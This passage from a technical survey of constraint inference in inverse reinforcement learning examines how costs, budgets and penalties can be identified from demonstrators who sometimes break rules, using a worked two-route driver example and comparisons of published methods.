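Here A is the extra reward an action brings over the demonstrator's policy, ζ is a non-negative number that can vary by state and action, and V_c is the demonstrator's expected future cost. For a hard constraint V_c is zero, so higher-reward actions that the demonstrator avoids must have a positive cost.

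For soft constraints, Yue and colleagues assume that the demonstrator is deterministic, which excludes the driver who takes the shortcut on 20% of trips. For that driver, the first condition would wrongly require the shortcut and the detour each to cost the same as the driver's average. The assumption also excludes most budgets. If the constraint binds, an optimal demonstrator uses the whole budget, and a deterministic policy can do this only if its total cost equals β. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many such totals. In the two-route example they are 0 and 1. A budget of 0 is a ban, and at a budget of 1 the constraint doesn't bind.

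They make the assumption because, when a demonstrator mixes several actions, the observer can't tell what each one costs without more information, such as whether the budget is used up and what each action's reward is. But the observer often has this information, and then mixing helps to identify the costs. A perfect optimiser mixes two actions only when r − λc is the same for both, so the difference in their costs equals the difference in their rewards divided by λ. For the two-route driver, the cost difference is 4/λ, which the observer therefore knows exactly, apart from scale.

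Even for deterministic demonstrators, too many soft constraints satisfy the conditions. The conditions test one change of action at a time, but a demonstrator with a budget can also break a rule in one place and offset the cost in another. Suppose a driver goes to the office on half of all days and to the airport on the rest. On office days, a closed road gives 1 more reward than the legal one and has a cost of 1. On airport days, a closed road gives 10 more reward and has a cost of 12. With a budget of 0.5, the best policy is to break the rule on every office day and never on airport days.

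If the airport cost is 1 instead of 12, all three conditions still hold, because the airport road brings more reward and has a higher cost than what the driver does. But the driver's policy is no longer optimal. Obeying on office days and using the closed road on airport days has the same total cost of 0.5 and earns 5 more than the legal roads would, while the driver's policy earns only 0.5 more. The correct condition requires a single multiplier λ for the whole problem. The office days show that λ is at most 1, so the airport road must have a cost of at least 10. Hard constraints don't have this difficulty, because any positive cost rules an action out, whatever its size.

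Yue and colleagues tested their algorithms on four gridworlds in which 5% of actions were random. In two of them, the similarity between the inferred and the true constraints levelled off below its maximum. They attribute this to the algorithms' preference for the smallest explanation, which left out forbidden cells that had no effect on the best route and would do so even with more data.

### What a known temperature settles

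With a noisily rational demonstrator, the gap is no longer free. It equals −τ log π_E(a | s), so

λ c(s, a) = r(s, a) − τ log π_E(a | s) − V(s) + γ E[ V(s′) ].

An observer who knows the reward, the temperature and the environment can therefore calculate the product λc up to potential shaping.

With τ = 1 and a budget of 0.2, the noisy driver on the three open roads takes the shortcut on 20% of trips, the third road on 70.5% and the detour on 9.5%. Adding −log π to each reward gives 11.61 for the shortcut and 8.35 for each of the other two. The two legal roads therefore have the same cost, as they should, and the penalty on the shortcut is 3.26. No cost that mixes in the reward fits, because it would make the third road's cost higher than the detour's.

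If the observer has the wrong temperature, the reward comes back into the cost. At an assumed temperature of 0.5, the same log gives the third road a penalty of 1 compared with the detour. In general, a substitute cost c + κr predicts the same noisy behaviour as the true cost if the temperature is

τ′ = τ / (1 + λκ).

So not knowing the temperature and not knowing how much reward is hidden in the cost are the same uncertainty.

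The observer may be able to measure the temperature τ if it knows from other evidence that two roads are both legal, and the driver uses both. The ratio of their shares then depends only on the difference in reward and on τ. Here the third road's reward is 2 higher than the other legal road's, and the driver takes it 7.4 times as often, so τ = 2 / ln 7.4, or about 1. The observer could not measure τ from the log with only two routes, because one of them was the suspected violation.

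Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply the theory behind these calculations, although they study the opposite problem, with a known cost and budget and an unknown reward. They prove that a noisy agent with a budget behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with the reward r − λc, as long as some policies leave part of the budget unused. They also describe all the rewards that explain a given behaviour. For exponential noise and one constraint, these are

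r(s, a) = τ log π_E(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ] + λ c(s, a),

for any function V and any λ ≥ 0, where λ must be zero if the budget isn't used up. This is the same equation as before, solved for r instead of λc.

An agent choosing once between actions with rewards of 0 and 2, at a temperature of 1, would pick the better action 88% of the time without a constraint. Suppose a constraint caps this at 75%. An observer who sees these three-to-one odds but doesn't know the rewards can conclude that they differ by at least ln 3, or 1.10. Any larger difference also fits, because a larger penalty from the constraint would offset it. If the observer knows the reward but not the cost, this ambiguity disappears, since a reward difference of 2 means the penalty must be 0.90. Cao and others (2021) had shown that, without a constraint, the reward can be identified up to shaping when choices have exponential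 noise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this generally fails when a constraint is binding.

Their results also show that what the observer can learn depends on the form of the noise. They repeat the example without a constraint and with a different penalty on predictability, based on squared probabilities. The agent then never takes the worse action, so the observer learns only that the better action's reward is at least 1 higher, and again cannot determine the exact gap. If human demonstrators also rule out bad options completely, a known temperature will not determine the costs of the options they never choose.

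Restricting the form of the unknown function can also help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the observer can recover the reward exactly if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and no combination of shaping and the costs equals a nonzero weighted sum of those features. The observer can check the second condition in advance by computing the rank of a matrix.

The same reasoning applies when the cost is unknown. Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of known features, and no combination of the reward and shaping can equal a nonzero sum of this kind. If two candidates (τ, λc) and (τ′, λ′c′) both explain a noisy demonstrator, their difference must be a multiple of the reward plus shaping. By assumption, that difference is zero, so the log determines λc and usually τ too. In the three-road example, the single feature "this road is closed" is enough.

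The restriction matters most when the learned function has to work in a different environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned under one set of dynamics gives the right behaviour under all slightly different dynamics and all budgets only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. Shaping that is harmless in the original environment can change the behaviour in a new one, as with the gate and the road behind it.

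Some later work does not try to separate λ from c. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare learning a cost function with learning only a correction to the reward, which takes the place of −λc. Their upper bound on the number of samples is larger for the cost function by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 at γ = 0.99. They explain that the cost method must also estimate how much extra reward each avoided action would bring. These bounds are for the worst case, so the difference in practice may be much smaller.

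The correction also has a penalty weight built into it, and Yue and colleagues show that changes in reward or dynamics can cancel its effect and make the resulting policy unsafe. Their cost method uses the feasible cost set from the 2024 work, including its assumption about deterministic demonstrators. Their sample-size comparison and transfer results therefore don't cover a demonstrator who mixes violations and compliance to meet a budget.

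### Fixing the unit and the zero point

The simplest way to fix the scale is to require every cost to be 0 or 1. Only k = 1 then keeps the costs in that form, and β becomes the expected discounted number of violations per episode, which is 0.2 per trip in the two-route example. A physical unit works equally well. If c is the number of minutes on closed roads, β is in minutes per trip, which a traffic engineer could compare with other data.

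Requiring every cost to be 0 or 1 usually rules out the other changes too. The harmless third road could not have a cost of 0.40, so κ = 1 is impossible. Shifting the violation from the gate to the road behind it would require a cost of 1.11, which is also not allowed. Without discounting, the shifted cost would be exactly 1, and the observer could not rule it out.

The convention can be wrong. Suppose a driver assigns a cost of 1 to taking one closed road and 0.5 to taking another, and uses up an average budget of 0.2 per trip by taking the second road on 40% of trips. An observer who assigns both roads a cost of 1 infers a budget of 0.4. An agent with that budget may take the first road on 40% of trips, twice as often as the driver would accept.

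To fix the zero point, it is enough to know that every state offers at least one action with no cost. Suppose this holds for both c and a shaped version c′. For c′, the smallest value of c(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)] over the actions must be zero in every state. Writing v = −η, this becomes

v(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ E[ v(s′) ] },

which is the equation for the lowest total cost that an agent can achieve from state s. With γ below 1 it has only one bounded solution. Since a free action is always available, that solution is zero everywhere, so η is zero and the two costs are the same.

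The assumption is reasonable for a driver choosing between roads, but it fails when an agent can already be violating the constraint. In Gaurav and colleagues' CartPole tasks, the cart may start inside the forbidden region, where every action incurs a cost.

If the temperature is known, every state has a free action and the unit of cost is fixed, an observer can identify the cost, price and budget of a binding constraint from a noisy demonstrator's behaviour. Without the unit, the observer can still learn λβ, the demonstrator's total penalty measured in reward. In the three-road example, λβ is 3.26 × 0.2, or about 0.65.

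### Several demonstrators

Having more demonstrators can replace some of these assumptions, depending on how the demonstrators differ. In the table, "rewards" means they share a cost and a budget but have different known rewards, "roads" means they share a cost, budget and reward but act in different environments, and "budgets" means they differ only in their budgets.

| Ambiguity | Different rewards | Different roads | Different budgets |
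|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of c and β | remains | remains | remains |
| Potential shaping | remains | can go | remains |
| Slack budget | goes if the constraint binds for someone | goes if the constraint binds somewhere | remains for anyone with slack |
| Reward mixed into the cost | can go | can go | remains |

Demonstrations under different rewards can reveal a slack budget. When a driver earns 5 by the shortcut and 6 by the detour, the rule has no effect, and the log shows only that β isn't negative. If another driver with the same budget earns 10 by the shortcut and takes it on 20% of trips, then β is 0.2 for both.

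An observer can also detect a substitute cost by comparing drivers with different rewards. Suppose one driver earns 10, 8 and 6 on the shortcut, the third road and the detour, and another earns 10, 6 and 8. Both have a budget of 0.2, so the first mixes the shortcut with the third road and the second mixes it with the detour. With κ = 1 and the first driver's reward added to the cost, the shared budget is 8.6. The second driver's total cost is 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 6 = 7, which is below that budget. This driver could then earn more by taking the shortcut more often, so the observed behavior would not be optimal and the observer can reject κ = 1. Closing the third road to the first driver and observing the new choice would lead to the same conclusion.

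If drivers share a known reward but have different budgets, an observer can infer the ratio of their budgets. If one driver takes the shortcut on 20% of trips and another on 5%, the first has four times the budget, whatever unit the cost is in. This holds only when the observer knows which road has zero cost, because potential shaping adds the same amount to both budgets. A starting potential of 0.3 changes budgets of 0.2 and 0.05 to 0.5 and 0.35. With more than two roads, mixing the reward into the cost also changes the ratio, because each driver's budget under the new cost rises with the reward that driver earns.

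The observer may not even need to know the rewards. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the fact that any mixture of allowed policies is also allowed, since its J_c is the average of the J_c of its parts. They represent each demonstrator by expected feature totals, such as the share of trips on each road, and treat every mixture of the demonstrators as safe. They prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. If the demonstrators are optimal for sufficiently varied rewards, the set grows until an agent with a new reward of the same kind loses no reward by staying inside it.

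With three roads and a budget of 0.2, mixtures of four drivers cover every policy that takes the shortcut on at most 20% of trips. Two of the drivers like the shortcut and use it on 20% of trips. On the remaining trips, one takes the third road and the other takes the detour. The last two drivers dislike the shortcut, so one always takes the third road and the other always takes the detour.

The demonstrators have to include people who don't want to break the rule. If the observer has demonstrations from only the two drivers who like the shortcut, every mixture of their policies takes it on exactly 20% of trips, so the safe set contains no policy that breaks the rule less often.

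Lindner and colleagues use this set to construct cost functions and budgets that an ordinary constrained learning algorithm can use, though there may be more or fewer of them than in the true problem. Each cost and its budget together describe one face of the set, and multiplying both by the same positive number describes the same face. Varied demonstrators therefore identify the set of permitted behaviour, which is all an agent needs for some purposes.

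Two other methods also use varied tasks. Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer hard constraints from an unlabelled mixture of demonstrators while also estimating what each group prefers. In a 6-by-6 grid, they simulated ten trips by an agent that prefers grass and ten by one that prefers rocks, and neither could enter water. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden. But with only two preferences, neither agent had a reason to visit several ordinary cells, so the method marked those as forbidden too.

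## What happens when a hard-constraint model is fitted to demonstrators who sometimes violate?

Most constraint-learning methods assume that the demonstrator never breaks the rule. A demonstrator with a violation budget sometimes does, so these methods can infer a constraint that is too loose or too strict. In the two-route example, where the driver takes the closed shortcut on 20% of trips, the strictest method infers that there is no rule. A popular relaxation of that method can infer a complete ban on the shortcut.

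### Forbidden episodes with probability zero

The strict model comes from Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their observer knows the reward and looks for a set C of forbidden state-action pairs. A noisily rational demonstrator then produces an episode ξ, with total reward R(ξ), with probability

P(ξ) = exp( R(ξ) / τ ) · 1_C(ξ) / Z(C).

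Here 1_C(ξ) is 0 if the episode contains any forbidden pair and 1 otherwise. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R/τ) over the allowed episodes, so the probabilities add to 1. This is the whole-episode formula that overrates gambles, and Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that it is exact only in deterministic environments.

Adding a constraint rules out some episodes and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. Let m be the total probability of the episodes it rules out. If no demonstration violates the constraint, each demonstration becomes more probable by a factor of 1/(1 − m). If even one does, the likelihood of the whole set drops to zero. The maximum-likelihood constraint is therefore the one with the largest m that no demonstration violates.

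Suppose a driver's log contains only detours and τ = 1. Without a constraint, the model gives the shortcut a probability of 98.2%, so m = 0.982 for a ban on it. The ban raises the probability of each detour from 1.8% to 100%, a factor of about 56, and the observer correctly infers that the shortcut is closed.

If the observer could forbid any set of state-action pairs, the best choice would be to forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only rules that each forbid a single state, action or feature. Their algorithm adds the rule that removes the most probability, recalculates the probabilities and repeats. After i rounds, the chosen rules remove at least 63% of the probability that the best combination of i rules would remove.

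The algorithm stops when another rule would do too little to bring the predicted episodes closer to the observed ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions. A rule that removes a fraction m of the remaining probability reduces this divergence by −ln(1 − m). At the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry chose, a rule must remove at least 9.5%.

They tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found the constraints that mattered but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading for the opposite corner of the bottom row would rarely make anyway. They also applied it to other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three harmless cells as forbidden.

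### One violation is enough

Scobee and Sastry point out that the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. A hard constraint gives any violation zero probability. If a driver takes the shortcut once in 1,000 trips, the model without a constraint gives the log a probability of about e⁻⁴⁰¹⁴, because detours are very unlikely under that model. But a ban on the shortcut gives the same log a probability of exactly zero, so the observer prefers the model without a constraint.

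If a demonstrator breaks a rule in 5% of episodes, the probability that 50 independent demonstrations contain no violation is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. An observer fitting a hard-constraint model would therefore discard the true rule about 92% of the time.

| Episodes with a violation | Chance of none in 10 demonstrations | In 50 | In 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 7.7% | 0.0035% |
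| 20% | 11% | 0.0014% | practically zero |

When demonstrators sometimes violate a rule, more demonstrations make a hard-constraint model more likely to miss it. This chance rises fastest for demonstrators with the largest violation budgets.

The driver takes the shortcut on 20% of the logged trips, so both routes appear in the log and the strict method can forbid neither. It returns no constraints and predicts that the driver takes the shortcut on 98% of trips. The divergence between this prediction and the log is 2.72, far above the stopping threshold. An observer can tell from this that the model fits badly, but no hard constraint on these two routes would reduce the divergence.

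In larger problems, the method may learn a weaker rule instead of none. Suppose a row of ten closed cells separates the start from the goal, and one demonstrator crosses the fourth cell. This demonstration rules out a constraint on the feature "closed cell", but the observer can still forbid the other nine cells individually. The fourth cell would then stay open, and an agent with a strong reason to cross the row would use it on nearly every trip.

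One could remove the violating demonstrations first, but the observer would have to know the constraint already to recognise them, unless someone has labelled the episodes as successes or failures. Scobee and Sastry hoped that later work would allow for constraints that demonstrators usually respect, making this step unnecessary. Even a perfect filter loses information about the violation budget. After it removes every shortcut trip, the two-route log contains only detours, and the observer correctly learns which road is closed but infers a budget of zero.

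For random environments, Scobee and Sastry assume that people supply only demonstrations that satisfy the constraints. Any episode in which chance led the agent to a state with no permitted action is therefore missing from the data, and they rescale the transition probabilities to match. If an action leads to such a state 10% of the time, the rescaled model gives that outcome zero probability in the recorded data. A complete log that included these accidents would contradict the model.

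### Replacing the ban with a number

Anwar and colleagues wanted to use this likelihood in continuous environments, where checking every state-action pair is impossible. They replaced the indicator 1_C with a neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pair. I will call this number φ(s, a), although φ stood for features in the discussion of MCE-ICRL. It should be close to 1 for permitted pairs and close to 0 for forbidden ones. The probability of an episode is then proportional to

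exp( R(ξ) / τ ) · φ(s₀, a₀) · φ(s₁, a₁) · …

Since φ equals exp(log φ), the product can move into the exponent. Leaving discounting aside, this gives

exp( (1/τ) · Σ [ r(s, a) + τ log φ(s, a) ] ).

Including φ in this formula is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty of −τ log φ from the reward. The penalty is 0 at φ = 1 and 0.69τ at φ = 0.5, and it grows without limit as φ approaches 0. When φ is above 0, the model assigns some probability to every violation, so a single violating demonstration no longer rules out the constraint.

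Training raises log φ on the demonstrations and lowers it on episodes from the current agent. In the two-route example, with φ fixed at 1 for the detour, the likelihood is highest when the model takes the shortcut on 20% of trips. At τ = 1 this requires a penalty of 5.39, so φ for the shortcut is e⁻⁵·³⁹, or about 0.0046. MCE-ICRL and MESC-IRL infer the same penalty from the demonstrations.

However, Anwar and colleagues train the agent with φ in a constraint rather than as a penalty. They give each episode a cost of 1 minus the product of its φ values and require the average cost to stay within a budget close to zero. The shortcut's cost is then 0.995, so an agent with a budget of zero never takes it.

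| Model of the two-route driver | Inferred rule | Share by the shortcut | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | cost 1, budget 0.2 | 20% | 6.80 |
| Strict likelihood | none | 98% | 9.93 |
| φ = 0.0046 as a penalty | penalty of 5.39 | 20% | 6.80 |
| φ = 0.0046 as a ban | shortcut forbidden | 0% | 6.00 |

The strict method violates the rule almost five times as often as the driver does. The relaxed method is accurate if the user treats φ as a penalty, but it loses 0.8 reward per trip if the user treats φ as a ban.

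Anwar and colleagues offer a proof that their constrained policy step produces the strict distribution, in which violating episodes have probability zero. The proof uses a separate λ for each episode, which is zero if the episode is within the budget and infinite if it is not. But the policy step uses a single λ for the average over all episodes, and a finite λ makes violating episodes rarer but not impossible. The policy step matches the strict distribution only in the limit where violations are banned outright.

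### Where the training loop settles

In the actual algorithm, the episodes that lower φ come from the agent trained under the near-ban. That agent avoids the shortcut while the demonstrator takes it on 20% of trips, so the next update raises φ above 0.0046, which is therefore no longer a fixed point.

Suppose the small budget is 0.01 and the agent optimises perfectly. It then takes the shortcut on a share 0.01/(1 − φ) of trips. The updates balance when this share is 20%, at φ = 0.95. The shortcut then has a cost of 0.05 and the budget is 0.01, both 1/20 of their values in the true constraint. In this idealised case, the algorithm designed for hard constraints would recover the soft constraint, much as Gaurav and colleagues' fixed-budget method does.

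A small change in φ greatly changes how often the agent takes the shortcut, from 10% of trips at φ = 0.90 to all of them at φ = 0.99. Anwar and colleagues also add a term to the objective that pushes φ towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. This term would lead the agent to commit more violations than the demonstrator does.

If the budget is zero, there is no balance. Any φ below 1 bans the shortcut and φ = 1 permits it on every trip, so the outcome depends on when training stops. Anwar and colleagues say they use a very small positive budget because a network's output never reaches exactly 1, so a zero budget would leave no permitted policy. However, their list of settings gives the budget as 0.0, which may be rounded.

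Anwar and colleagues' experiments don't test any of this, because they use hard constraints throughout. In one, an agent on a rectangular track earns 3 points whenever it moves onto a marked tile. An agent that knows only this reward steps back and forth on one tile. The demonstrator drives around the track as intended, and the method learns to do so too. In two others, simulated HalfCheetah and Ant robots may not go more than 3 units behind the start, although moving backwards is easier for them. The method reached the demonstrator's level of reward in all three experiments, and also when they transferred the Ant constraint to a different robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs.

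GAIL-Constraint, one of the comparison methods, also fails on soft constraints, but in a different way. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the agent's and adds the logarithm of its output to the reward. If the demonstrator never takes the shortcut, the ideal classifier's output there is 0 and the penalty is infinite, as it should be. If the demonstrator takes it on 20% of trips, the output also depends on how often the agent takes it. At τ = 1, the two-route agent settles at taking the shortcut on 92% of trips, where the classifier's penalty on the shortcut relative to the detour is only 1.62. The penalty can't grow to the 5.39 needed to match the demonstrator, because a classifier can't separate two drivers who behave alike, so the penalty shrinks as the agent's behavior approaches the demonstrator's.

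### The comparison on soft-constraint tasks

Gaurav and colleagues compared their fixed-budget method with GAIL-Constraint and with Anwar and colleagues' method, using 50 demonstrations per dataset on the simulated tasks. The first table gives the mean squared error of the learned cost, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the error of a network that forbids nothing, which can be calculated from the position and direction rules and Gaurav and colleagues' grid of test points. There is no such figure for the gridworlds.

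| Task | Anwar and colleagues | GAIL-Constraint | Fixed budget | Forbidding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld A | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 | – |
| Gridworld B | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 | – |
| CartPole, move right | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| CartPole, middle | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Ant | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The hard-constraint method did no better on Ant than a network that forbids nothing, and its error was the same to two decimal places in all five runs. On the second CartPole task it did only slightly better. These results are consistent with a hard-constraint model failing to learn the rule when demonstrators violate it, but also with a network that has learned very small costs in the right places, like the cost of 0.05 in the two-route example. With a budget close to zero, such a cost can describe the correct constraint,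 yet the error would hardly differ from that of a network that forbids nothing.

The second table gives the distance between the learned agent's visits and the demonstrator's, the same measure as for the slippery gridworlds.

| Task | Anwar and colleagues | GAIL-Constraint | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld A | 1.73 | 1.76 | 0.36 |
| Gridworld B | 2.15 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| CartPole, move right | 12.32 | 1.80 | 1.63 |
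| CartPole, middle | 13.21 | 7.23 | 3.04 |
| Ant | 9.50 | 8.02 | 6.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 7.50 | 14.38 | 10.16 |

The fixed-budget method has the lowest figure on five of the six tasks, though on Gridworld B and the first CartPole task its lead over GAIL-Constraint is much smaller than the variation between runs. On HalfCheetah, the hard-constraint method matched the demonstrator's behaviour better, despite a cost error seven times as large. Gaurav and colleagues found that the hard-constraint agent spent less time near and behind the starting point and more time well ahead of it. They attribute this to a better policy for this task and suggest that their own method would match it with a stronger constrained-learning algorithm. The difference of 2.66 between the two methods is smaller than either standard deviation, 4.97 for the hard-constraint method and 7.49 for the fixed-budget method.

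The two tables do not isolate the effect of assuming a hard constraint, because the methods differ in too many other ways. Gaurav and colleagues adapted the code for the two other methods from Anwar and colleagues. That code runs a fixed number of time steps per training round, while the code for Gaurav and colleagues' own method runs a fixed number of episodes. Their method needs many more steps in total, because every change to the cost requires a full round of policy training. On Ant and HalfCheetah it also used a highly optimised algorithm for constrained learning. On Gridworld A it finished in 1 hour 16 minutes, while the hard-constraint method took 10 hours 43 minutes, a difference due more to the programs than to the constraints.

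Gaurav and colleagues also tuned the two methods unevenly. They searched over budgets for their own method on the CartPole and robot tasks, but for the hard-constraint method they kept settings that worked to some extent on two of the synthetic tasks. They acknowledge that the hard-constraint method may need separate tuning for each environment.

In the gridworlds, Gaurav and colleagues chose a budget of 0.99 to forbid every costly cell, so the demonstrations should contain few or no violations, and a hard-constraint model should fit them well. Yet the hard-constraint method's error on Gridworld B was five times that of the fixed-budget method. At least this part of the gap must have a cause other than the type of constraint.

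The misfit should matter most on the CartPole tasks, because the cart may start inside the forbidden region and a demonstration can therefore contain violations however well the demonstrator behaves. Under the strict likelihood, one such start among the 50 demonstrations would rule out the true constraint. The hard-constraint method's behaviour was also furthest from the demonstrator's on these tasks. But on the first of them GAIL-Constraint, which has no budget either, came about as close to the demonstrator's behaviour as the fixed-budget method did.

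Gaurav and colleagues made the robot tasks harder by moving the limit from 3 units behind the start to 1. The hard-constraint method had succeeded at 3, so its failure on Ant could be due to the new position, violations in the demonstrations, or the training settings. To separate these causes, one would run the same program on the same demonstrations with a positive budget and a near-zero budget, then repeat the comparison with demonstrators whose budgets differ.

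### Demonstrations with random violations

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* varies how often the demonstrations violate the constraint. Its standard demonstrations contain no violations, because they come from an agent trained under the true constraint and include only the episodes that satisfy it. In a separate test, the agent takes enough random actions while generating the data that 20%, 50% or 80% of the episodes contain a violation.

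As this share rose, the learned agents violated the constraint more often and collected less reward before their first violation. The classifier methods, including a version of GAIL-Constraint, deteriorated most. Anwar and colleagues' method was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. These results are for HalfCheetah, and the benchmark presents them as curves without a table.

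These results reveal little about demonstrators with a violation budget, because the violations come from random actions rather than choices. A driver with a budget breaks the rule where that brings the most reward, while an agent that acts at random breaks it wherever it happens to be. If the violations are accidents, the learner should infer the rule and violate it less often than the demonstrators did, but if they result from a budget, the learner should reproduce them. The benchmark scores every method by how rarely its agent breaks the true rule, so a method that correctly inferred a budget would score worse as the demonstrators' violations increased.

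In the two-route example, an agent that matches the log takes the shortcut as often as the driver does, whether on 20%, 50% or 80% of trips. These shares are correct if the driver has a budget, but the agent's benchmark score would fall steadily as the share rose.

This may also explain why the method of Anwar and colleagues held up best. Treating φ as a near-ban makes the agent stricter than the demonstrators whenever the learned cost is clearly above zero. That strictness is an error if the demonstrators meant to use a violation budget, but a useful correction if they violated the constraint by mistake.

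Agents in this benchmark can violate the constraint even when trained on clean demonstrations. Those trained with Anwar and colleagues' method did so in 40% of test episodes on HalfCheetah, 73% on the pendulum and 88% on Swimmer, but in none on Ant. The rates for VICRL, the benchmark's own method, were 0%, 39%, 59% and 2%, in the same order. Where the violation rate is already high with clean demonstrations, there is little room to measure how much violating demonstrations add.

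On the benchmark's 7-by-7 gridworlds with violation-free demonstrations, most methods reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour well but made the opposite error, in most cases forbidding more cells than the true constraint did. Some methods penalise large constraints, but this had little effect. Over-constraining can therefore happen without violations in the demonstrations, so an observer who finds too many forbidden cells can't conclude that the demonstrator had a violation budget.

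### A recent method for safe demonstrations

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) still assume perfect compliance in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, requiring the demonstrator to satisfy the constraint at every step with probability 1. They aim to learn constraints without collecting unsafe data, which is an advantage for a physical robot. They report that, in simulation, their method learns more accurate constraints and produces safer agents than earlier methods that learn from a fixed dataset.

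One approach uses the conditions that hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. If a demonstrator could gain reward by slightly changing an action but doesn't, a constraint must be in the way, and the demonstrator must be at its boundary. For constraints of a known form, such as a speed limit of unknown value, the method considers only values that no recorded point violates, and searches for the one under which the demonstrations come closest to meeting these conditions.

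Suppose that 50 motorists all want to drive as fast as possible on a road with a limit of 120 km/h, and that 49 drive at 120 and one drives at 130. The method can't return 120, because one recorded point exceeds it. It returns 130, the only remaining value that explains any motorist's speed, and leaves the other 49 unexplained. One violation has moved the estimate by 10 km/h, just as one shortcut trip removes the ban in Scobee and Sastry's method. Anyone who checked the fit would at least notice the 49 unexplained motorists.

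When the form of the constraint is unknown, Zhang and colleagues use a neural network and penalise it for forbidding demonstrated points, so a demonstrated violation counts against the true constraint but does not rule it out. They also use a learned model of the environment to generate behaviour that is close to the demonstrations but would earn more reward. An unconstrained demonstrator would have preferred this behaviour, so the network learns to forbid it.

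A demonstrator with a budget would give this procedure contradictory examples. When the two-route driver takes the detour, the shortcut is the higher-reward alternative, so the network learns to forbid it. On the other days the driver takes the shortcut, and the network learns to permit it. The shortcut therefore gets both labels, and the network's output depends on how training weighs them. The model cannot represent a road that the driver may take one day in five.

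## Does a budget predict anything that a fixed penalty does not?

At τ = 1, a budget of 0.2 and a fixed penalty of 5.39 per violation fit the two-route log equally well, and recording more of the same trips would never distinguish them. Their predictions differ once the rewards change.

### Paying more for the shortcut

Suppose the shortcut starts to pay 12 instead of 10, while the detour still pays 6. With the fixed penalty, the shortcut is worth 12 − 5.39 = 6.61 to the driver, more than the detour, and the driver takes it with probability

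1 / (1 + exp(5.39 − 6)) ≈ 0.65.

A driver with a budget of 0.2 still takes the shortcut on 20% of trips. The penalty that keeps this driver within the budget rises from 5.39 to 7.39, the same 2-unit increase as the pay.

| Pay for the shortcut | Share without a constraint | Share with a penalty of 5.39 | Share with a budget of 0.2 | Price under the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99.8% | 65% | 20% | 7.39 |
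| 10 | 98% | 20% | 20% | 5.39 |
| 8 | 88% | 3.3% | 20% | 3.39 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.5% | 20% | 1.39 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.06% | 12% | 0 |

A fixed penalty stays the same while the number of violations varies, whereas a budget caps the number of violations and lets the effective penalty vary. When the shortcut's reward is only 4, the driver would take it on 12% of trips even with no constraint, so the budget has no effect, but a fixed penalty would still deter almost all of those trips.

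The models also make different predictions when the available roads change but the pay on each road does not. If a legal third road that pays 8 opens, the penalty model predicts that the driver takes the shortcut on 2.9% of trips. The budget model still predicts 20%, which corresponds to a penalty of 3.26.

The gap between the two predictions depends on the temperature τ. Under a fixed penalty, raising the shortcut's pay by 2 multiplies the odds of taking it by e^(2/τ). At τ = 4, the penalty that fits the original log is 9.5, and with this penalty the driver would take the shortcut 29% of the time at the higher pay, not far from the budget's 20%. At τ close to 0, the fitted penalty is 4, and the driver would take the shortcut every day, up from 20% of the time.

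Which model is right depends on the driver. A driver who weighs the risk of a fine against the time saved should respond to the pay, while one who thinks the residents will put up with one trip in five should not. An observer who knows the rewards and the temperature can check which model fits by recording the same driver at two levels of pay and inferring a penalty from each log separately, for example with MESC-IRL. The two inferred penalties agree under the penalty model, but the second is higher by 2 under the budget model.

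### The case for learning only a penalty

The methods of Gaurav and colleagues and of Anwar and colleagues solve three nested problems. They search for a cost, and for each cost they solve a constrained decision problem by searching for the multiplier λ and the best policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the search for λ is unnecessary.

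Their starting point is a game from Kim and colleagues, in which one player chooses c and λ to make the demonstrator look as good as possible compared with the learner, while the learner chooses the policy π:

max over c and λ, min over π, of J_{r−λc}(π_E) − J_{r−λc}(π).

The cost and the multiplier appear only as the product λc. If the set of candidate costs contains every positive multiple of each of its members, the player can choose the product directly and drop λ. The problem is then ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward has a known part r and an unknown correction −c.

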